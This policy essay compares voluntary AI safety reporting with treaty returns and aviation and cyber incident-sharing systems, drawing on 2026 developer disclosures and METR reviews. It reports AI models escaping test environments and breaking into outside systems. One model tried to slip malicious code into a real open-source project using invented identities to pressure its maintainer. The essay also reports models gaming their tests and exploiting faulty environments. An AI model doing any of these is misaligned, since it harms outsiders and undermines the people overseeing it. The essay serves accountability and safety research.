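Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was short, and the company published a fuller one at the end of April. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

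OpenAI's explanation is the easiest to defend, because GPT-4.1 was not the company's most capable model and the White House commitments covered only models that advanced the frontier. Google's is weaker, because people with free accounts could use the "experimental" model within days. But both explanations depend on words that the companies interpret for themselves, as governments do when they decide which disease outbreaks are unusual enough to report on Form B. The xAI adviser's answer did not address the missing report. If the company had done the tests, it could have published the results.

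A report that arrives six weeks after a model's release has missed much of the period when it would have been most useful. People start using and misusing a model on the day it comes out, and developers replace their models every few months. Delays of three to six weeks therefore matter, even though they are short compared with those of BWC returns that arrive in September.

A report published on release day can also be late, because staff may already have been using the model for some time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. This can distort outsiders' view of the field. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have attributed its recent progress to a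 single jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

### Are companies becoming more open?

Two regular scorecards track what the developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how their main models are made, tested and used. The average score was 37 in the first edition in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

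The average fell partly because the 2025 edition had new and stricter indicators and covered some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because that year the developers began sending the researchers information they hadn't published before. The three averages therefore don't show whether a typical company became more or less open, but they do show that most companies still withhold a great deal.

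In the 2025 index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. The index's compilers think that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, scorecards may push the least transparent companies to disclose more but have little effect on the rest.

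IBM scored highest on this index, but it is one of the eight Seoul signatories without a proper safety framework. A developer can be very open about its data and computing power without explaining what it would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute focuses more on danger. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, or 2.66 where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

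In the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of AI companies' grades, information sharing has the highest top grade, a B+, and is the only one of the six areas in which no company failed. The best grade for plans to keep control of AI more capable than people is a D+. These grades are judgements, and the institute campaigns for slower AI development, so a different panel might well have been more generous. The comparison between areas is probably more reliable than the overall level, because the same experts graded every area. Companies are evidently more willing to publish information about their models than to accept limits on what they do with them.

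Companies' rankings can change quickly. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta among the worst performers in the December 2025 edition. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

### A voluntary return for AI companies

AI's closest equivalent to a CBM return is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the framework and asks every participant the same questions about how it manages risks, handles incidents and shares information. The questions follow the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Unlike most BWC returns, the answers are public.

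The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025 and asked for the first reports by 15 April, the same date BWC returns are due. It encouraged yearly updates, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised to take part. Seven are Japanese, and the others include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developers.

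The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. More than a year later, on 4 May 2026, the number of organisations with published reports was still 25, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*, though some of them may have updated their answers in the meantime.

Nobody has listed the organisations that ought to report under the Hiroshima framework, so its participation rate cannot be calculated. The framework is weaker than the BWC in this respect. Iceland's missing return appears as a gap in the BWC support unit's table, but a developer that ignores the framework does not appear anywhere.

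Like the BWC's support unit, the OECD has tried to make reporting easier. On 28 May 2026 it launched a second version of its reporting framework, designed to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Organisations can now report at any time, and those that did so by 1 September will feature in the next analysis. More reports from small firms would raise the total but would not fill the most important gaps, which are among the large developers.

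### Promises that companies can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the safety frameworks. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, regardless of what other developers did. The third version dropped that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. In place of the old pledge, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks.

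The argument about competition is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic had strong rivals and made the promise anyway. A promise to pause is only tested when pausing would set the company back. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders should not have given it much weight. Still, Anthropic made the change openly, which makes it more reliable than a company that looked more committed because it kept the old wording but privately intended to ignore it.

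The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". All four companies were among the six whose frameworks contained every element METR looked for in December 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

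The BWC's reporting system does not have this failing. A government can ignore the request for a return, but it cannot rewrite the request without the agreement of every other state party. An AI company can revise its framework whenever it likes, and all twelve frameworks provide for revision. This freedom also let Google DeepMind extend its framework to models that manipulate people, a risk few companies had considered in 2023.

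### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's new risk reports have had more outside scrutiny than any other voluntary AI disclosure, mostly from METR. The first report came out in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed its section on AI that speeds up AI research and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

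The second report, published in mid-August, ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. The company therefore revised its previous assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. Like Britain's late additions to its account of wartime germ research, this honest correction showed that an earlier report had been wrong and that outsiders had been unable to tell.

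The August report also stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in the company's own policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

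METR had also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

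METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. So the public report understated the acceleration without containing a false number. The figure of 1.97 was below two, but a reader would not have guessed that Anthropic was so close to the threshold, or that the company thought it might have crossed it.

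### What METR could see and what it could publish

The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to use those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI for the analysis.

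METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

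Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

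That concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell this concern from a wish to avoid embarrassment, as they did when the United States left its bomblet project out of its BWC returns. Unlike readers of those returns, METR's readers at least know where the gaps are, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

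The terms of access have varied. For a lighter review of the August report's section on misaligned AI, three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. After the company commented, the researchers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

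METR's independence also has limits. Midway through the longer investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could not insist on the check because it needs a company's invitation, unlike an OPCW inspector, who can rely on a treaty. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

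Even so, the BWC has never had this kind of verification. Outsiders compared Anthropic's public report with evidence the public could not see, found that its wording gave the wrong impression, and published their finding within three months. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, so METR could not have detected something the company was determined to hide. But it could catch selective reporting, which is probably more common.

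People read AI developers' safety reports. Few of the officials who prepare BWC returns regularly look at other states' returns, whereas a review of Anthropic's August report was published the day after the report appeared. Cotra's post came out the day after METR's assessment and argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. By then, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

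## Do companies share AI incidents when sharing is voluntary?

Companies sometimes share AI incidents voluntarily. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, and nine days later Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. But outsiders can see very little of what passes through the channels for sharing AI incidents, and nobody can calculate a participation rate because the number of reportable incidents is unknown.

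Incidents are harder for companies to share than policies such as safety frameworks, because reporting an incident means disclosing their own failure. A regulator or an injured party may use the report against the company, and rivals can learn from the mistake without making it themselves. The company already knows what happened, so most of the benefit of reporting goes to others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the value of sharing falls quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

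Two older American systems faced similar problems. One now receives about 100,000 reports a year, while the other lost two-thirds of its participants in four years.

### How aviation gets pilots to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

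The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in May 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if their reports went to an agency that could not punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, though most come from pilots. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter to clarify details. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip of the form with their name on it, and destroys the original.

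The returned strip proves that the pilot filed. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, as long as the pilot filed within ten days and broke the rule unintentionally. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report their mistakes quickly.

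The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. The total has passed 2.3 million. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had almost recovered by 2023. The number of reports therefore seems to depend partly on how much people fly, so an increase need not mean that flying has become more dangerous.

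NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients act anyway. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

Anyone can search a public database of selected reports with the names removed. But NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that the agency does not verify the reports. The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots had the same problem and did not report it.

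### Why a cyber programme lost its participants

In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) under a 2015 law. The programme is free and voluntary. It lets companies and government bodies exchange "indicators" (machine-readable signs of an attack) and ways to defend against the attack.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

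| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Nearly all of the increase in volume in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies. Everyone else contributed about 1.5 million items, not much more than in 2023. The collapse in 2022 was also due to one participant, a federal body that stopped taking part after sharing about nine million items.

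The inspector general blames the loss of participants partly on CISA's poor outreach. CISA officials also said that much commercial security software did not support the required format well, that some agencies lacked the staff to prepare data, and that recipients struggled to pick out the threats relevant to their own industry. An earlier report, DHS OIG (2022), found that the quality of the information had improved little in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still rising. Perhaps many organisations left because they found little they could use.

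The evidence that the programme is useful is thin. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and got answers from ten, all of them private. Those ten found the programme useful, but people who had given up on it might have disagreed.

Confidentiality does not explain why the aviation system did so much better, because CISA also hides contributors' names. The 2015 law even gives companies some protection from lawsuits over what they share. The information companies share through AIS is also less awkward to disclose, since an indicator usually describes somebody else's attack, while a pilot often has to admit a mistake.

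The rewards probably matter more. Pilots get protection only if they file a report, whereas AIS participants can receive everyone else's indicators without contributing any. A pilot fills out one form for NASA, and an expert reads it. AIS participants need compatible software and staff to run it, and most of what AIS sends out passes from machine to machine.

NASA's system also has far more reporters than AIS, so it would lose little if a few pilots stopped filing, whereas AIS lost most of its volume when one participant left. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so any sharing scheme among them would be just as vulnerable to a single departure. Pilots can also report to NASA without their airline's permission, while an AI researcher who sees a near miss usually needs the employer's consent to tell outsiders.

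### Databases built from the news

The best-known public collections of AI incidents depend very little on reports from companies. Volunteers and a small editorial staff run the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Anyone can submit an incident, usually by sending a link to a press article. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage and to write the summaries.

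Incident databases that rely on news reports work well enough for harms that journalists hear about, such as a wrongful arrest or a deepfake scam. They miss a dangerous failure in a laboratory unless the developer announces it or someone leaks it. They can also repeat and magnify errors. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", says the incidents led to "a temporary halt in AI training". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused only the higher-risk training environments, for several weeks. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

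In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, separate from the Hiroshima framework it runs for the G7. It lists 29 items a report might cover, such as the system involved, the harm and the people affected. If governments and databases all used it, readers could compare incidents from different countries. But it is a template, so it has no contributors and gives companies no new reason to report.

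### Sharing among six companies

The only formal agreement among the main developers belongs to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. All the Forum's members signed it in March 2025. According to the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), it had six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what members may share:

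- weaknesses in models, including ways around their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously

A member may use what it receives only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing. The Forum also added legal protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law. These should reduce two of the main risks of sharing, but the agreement is not mainly about incidents. If a model attacked outsiders during a test, that might count as evidence of a harmful capability, but no category clearly requires a member to tell the others that its own safety precautions failed.

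In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of known ways around safeguards. By May, the Forum was reporting that this sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It did not say how many reports there were, how many came from each company, or what the specific improvements were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members contribute or whether, as in AIS, one supplies most of the material.

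Some secrecy is justified, since a public list of ways around safeguards would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But the Forum could publish yearly totals without revealing the contents, as CISA does.

The Forum also argues in its May paper that sharing information should not automatically create a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. This position suits the Forum's members, but the aviation record partly supports it, since the FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports for much the same reason. NASA can also publish pilots' accounts because any of thousands of pilots might have written a given report. With six companies and a few well-known models, removing a company's name would often not hide who was responsible.

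| System | Who contributes | How much | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mostly pilots, also controllers and other staff | About 100,000 reports a year | Selected reports, without names |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 105 companies and public bodies in 2024 | 10.3 million items in 2024, most from one company | Yearly totals |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and members of the public, mostly from press reports | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Everything published |
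| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody directly | None of its own | The template |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Up to six developers | Unpublished | General descriptions |

### What happened in the UK test

The fullest public account of an AI incident so far came from a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on each. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

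UK AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report*, AISI found no resulting harm but judged that several cases came close to causing it.

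The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI published its report on 4 August, one week after it discovered the problem. By contrast, an outbreak listed on the BWC's Form B may be more than a year old by the time other governments read about it.

Other disclosures came before and after AISI's report:

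| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests |
| 4 August | AISI | The incident of 25 to 28 July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Changes to its own security and its rules for outside testers |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident of its own, from January, and corrections to its July account |
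| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic | Separate studies of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in AISI's test |

In a statement to the press on 4 August, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely and promised to investigate, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic published its detailed account of the AISI case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), eleven weeks later.

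AISI sells no models, so unlike an AI company, it had no customers to lose and no rivals to help by reporting. Its report was still awkward for the institute, which admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live, and had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which made the task appear impossible.

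### What another tester would need to know

AISI's August report also shows what a useful incident report contains, which is roughly the information another laboratory would need to avoid the same failure.

| Question | AISI's answer on 4 August |
|---|---|
| Which models, and with which safeguards off? | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both without their cyber filters |
| How often did it happen? | In nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
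| What were the test conditions? | Open internet, no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and faulty task instructions in some runs |
| Whom did it affect? | A software maintainer and other outsiders. AISI had contacted affected parties and worked with GitHub, which hosts the project |
| How did it come to light? | General security monitoring flagged it on the fourth day |
| Why did the models do it? | To finish a hard task. AISI could not say how far they understood that the people were real |
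| What will change? | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable |

Readers of such a report need the number of runs, which is easy to leave out. The other five models had 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and none of those runs went wrong. This does not show that the models are safe, because a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still get through nine runs without trouble about one time in eight. This rough calculation assumes that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

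None of this requires publishing how the attack worked. Testers who need the technical details could get them privately. A channel like the Forum's would work for this if it included government institutes, which so far it does not.

The hardest question was why the models acted as they did, and AISI did not try to answer it in a week. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported on simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, which is a strong reason to share such reports beyond the developer concerned.

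Anthropic's incidents show the risk of explaining too early. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. After rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing the targets were simulated. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

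The Forum warned in its May paper that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and this case partly supports that. But waiting until September would have left other laboratories unaware of a danger they could act on in July. Reporting the facts quickly and the causes later would avoid most of the problem, and AISI came close to doing that.

### Finding the incidents in the first place

Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit a mountain, but an AI developer may not know that its model has done something dangerous, because the evidence is in test records that nobody has read closely.

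OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It encouraged other laboratories to do the same in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI had also reviewed around 40,000 old transcripts by the time of its August report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This is good evidence that disclosure helps other organisations. These disclosures were public, and it is unknown whether the companies had also exchanged details through the Forum.

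Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. The company noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently, and found a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

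In January, six months before the AISI incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. If Anthropic had noticed at the time and told other testers, they would have had good reason to check their internet controls. The incident resembles the United flight of 1974, except that United's pilots knew about their near miss and had no way to tell other airlines, while Anthropic had ways to tell others but hadn't noticed the break-in.

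The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence about whether companies disclose failures that stay internal. All the incidents in the table of disclosures involved outsiders or an escape from a test environment, and the organisations that the models attacked might have made the incidents public anyway. Anthropic's August post does mention some internal problems. In February, the company had undone three days of a model's training after the model learned to game its tests. It also found faulty test environments that models had exploited without reaching outside systems, but disclosed them only in a sentence or two. An aviation-style reporting system would collect near misses like these.

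Readers can't infer much from other developers' silence either. A company that has published no incidents may have searched thoroughly and found none, may have found some and kept them private, or may never have looked. In September Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it also published how many transcripts it had searched, readers could tell whether it had looked for incidents during periods when it reported none.

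## What do governments tell one another about their AI systems?

Governments tell one another very little about their AI systems, and almost none of it on a regular schedule. Dozens have endorsed principles for military AI, and the UN has asked all 193 of its members for their views on it, but nobody asks them for anything like a yearly CBM return. The BWC is a closer comparison for governments than for companies, because its reports also come from states guarding military secrets. Governments also have a similar reason to report, since one that can't tell how a rival's autonomous drones will behave, or how well the rival has tested them, is likely to assume the worst.

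### What governments could disclose

The fullest early list of confidence-building measures for AI is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It sets out 13 possible measures. In the one most like a CBM return, governments would publish how they test military AI before using it, without revealing what any particular system can do. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without sharing its own reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre fear that militaries could cut testing short because each expects a rival to deploy first, and they think openness about testing would make this less likely.

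They also acknowledge that a country that learns to test better will end up with weapons that work better, and that this country may be an enemy. Sharing only an outline of the process would limit this risk, but readers would learn little from it. A government could describe a rigorous process and skip it in a crisis.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, are more hopeful about separating safety from military advantage. Reporting on a workshop that OpenAI and a research centre at Berkeley organised, with contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft and several think tanks, they argue that research on making models safe is separate enough from research on making them powerful for rivals to cooperate on the first and keep the second secret. That seems right for some things, such as lists of dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse,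 but it is less convincing for weapons, since a system that hits the wrong target is both unsafe and ineffective.

Companies would carry out many of the measures that Shoker and colleagues propose. Developers would share safety tests with each other and publish system cards. For models used in defence, the cards would also cover the risk that operators trust the system too much. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders would struggle to check these documents, and that adversaries might exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Governments could make smaller disclosures, such as naming the officials who must approve the development, purchase and use of the most worrying systems. These disclosures would resemble the more factual parts of the BWC forms and would give away very little.

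Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement on autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. States would agree on how these systems should behave near other countries' forces, and might warn each other before sending them into disputed areas. Other governments could not inspect a drone's code, but they could see whether it kept to the rules, which is a check that readers of a BWC return don't have.

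The agreement could also include a hotline, but it would work only if both sides used it. Shoker and colleagues recount that the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States.

Horowitz and Scharre also propose that nuclear powers promise that only humans will make launch decisions. Other governments could not easily verify this promise, but they would lose little if one state broke it, because most states would presumably sign only if humans already made their launch decisions. The promise would therefore change little, though it might reassure other governments.

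More recent proposals borrow from European arms control. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, looks to the European Union for ways around the deadlock in global talks on military AI. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should build on the Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures for Europe and its neighbours. Since its first version in 1990, the Vienna Document has combined yearly exchanges of military information with inspections. An AI version with both exchanges and inspections would be more demanding than anything the BWC has, and so harder to negotiate.

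### Who would receive the information?

BWC returns go to an office that collects them, but most of the measures that Horowitz and Scharre describe rely on public statements or direct talks between militaries. Shoker and colleagues conclude that sharing information about incidents would require a reliable third party with enough staff to take in reports and keep the database accurate. Their participants suggested options ranging from new offices inside existing government agencies to a new international institution, but did not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would join or how to verify the reports.

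*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) gives some evidence of what governments would accept. It describes a workshop that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in May 2024 with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored ten ideas, most in two versions, from 1 (not acceptable, or no impact) to 4 (highly acceptable, or high impact).

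| Idea | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Pay to train the experts who review whether AI weapons are legal | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Publish how the country carries out those reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Set up a new international mechanism to discuss AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
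| Create a UN expert group on AI confidence-building measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences are mostly small, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have voted differently. Still, the two least acceptable ideas were those that would create a new body, and delegates preferred paying for training to publishing their own procedures. Some of the reluctance is probably because small delegations already struggle to attend all the meetings. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". But a reporting system without a permanent office has nobody to send reminders or notice gaps. None of the ten ideas was a standard form with a yearly deadline.

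### Did the proposals learn from the BWC?

Of these three sources, only Puscas discusses the BWC's filing record. She describes the submission of forms as "rather scant and inconsistent" and points out that a state may declare no major changes despite big advances in its biotechnology industry. She also reports the view of UNIDIR's own specialists that unwillingness is a bigger and more persistent problem than a shortage of staff. The Johns Hopkins interviewees put more weight on the work involved in reporting. The specialists' view probably holds for military AI, because the countries with the most to report have plenty of officials.

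Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss the BWC returns in their main text. Shoker and colleagues mistakenly list the BWC among treaties with third-party verification. The error matters because much of what their workshop proposed was voluntary reporting that, like the BWC's, outsiders cannot easily check.

### What governments have endorsed

In February 2023 the United States announced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By that November, 45 countries had joined, though not China, according to the South China Morning Post. By March 2024, 54 had joined. That month, 161 people from 60 countries attended the first full meeting, and endorsers planned three working groups (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)).

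The declaration's ten measures include testing military AI throughout its life, making it possible to audit, and having senior officials review its most consequential uses, according to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. Endorsers also promise to release appropriate information about how they are carrying out the measures, which is the closest thing in military AI to a request for a return. But the declaration does not specify which facts to release, when or to whom. It also creates no register of who has done so, so nobody can say how many of the 54 states that had made the promise by March 2024 have kept it.

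Steene and Jenks, in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration was only meant to start a process, with regular talks among endorsers to follow. Steene helped to develop the declaration. The BWC's measures also began as a short text, but within a year they had forms and a deadline.

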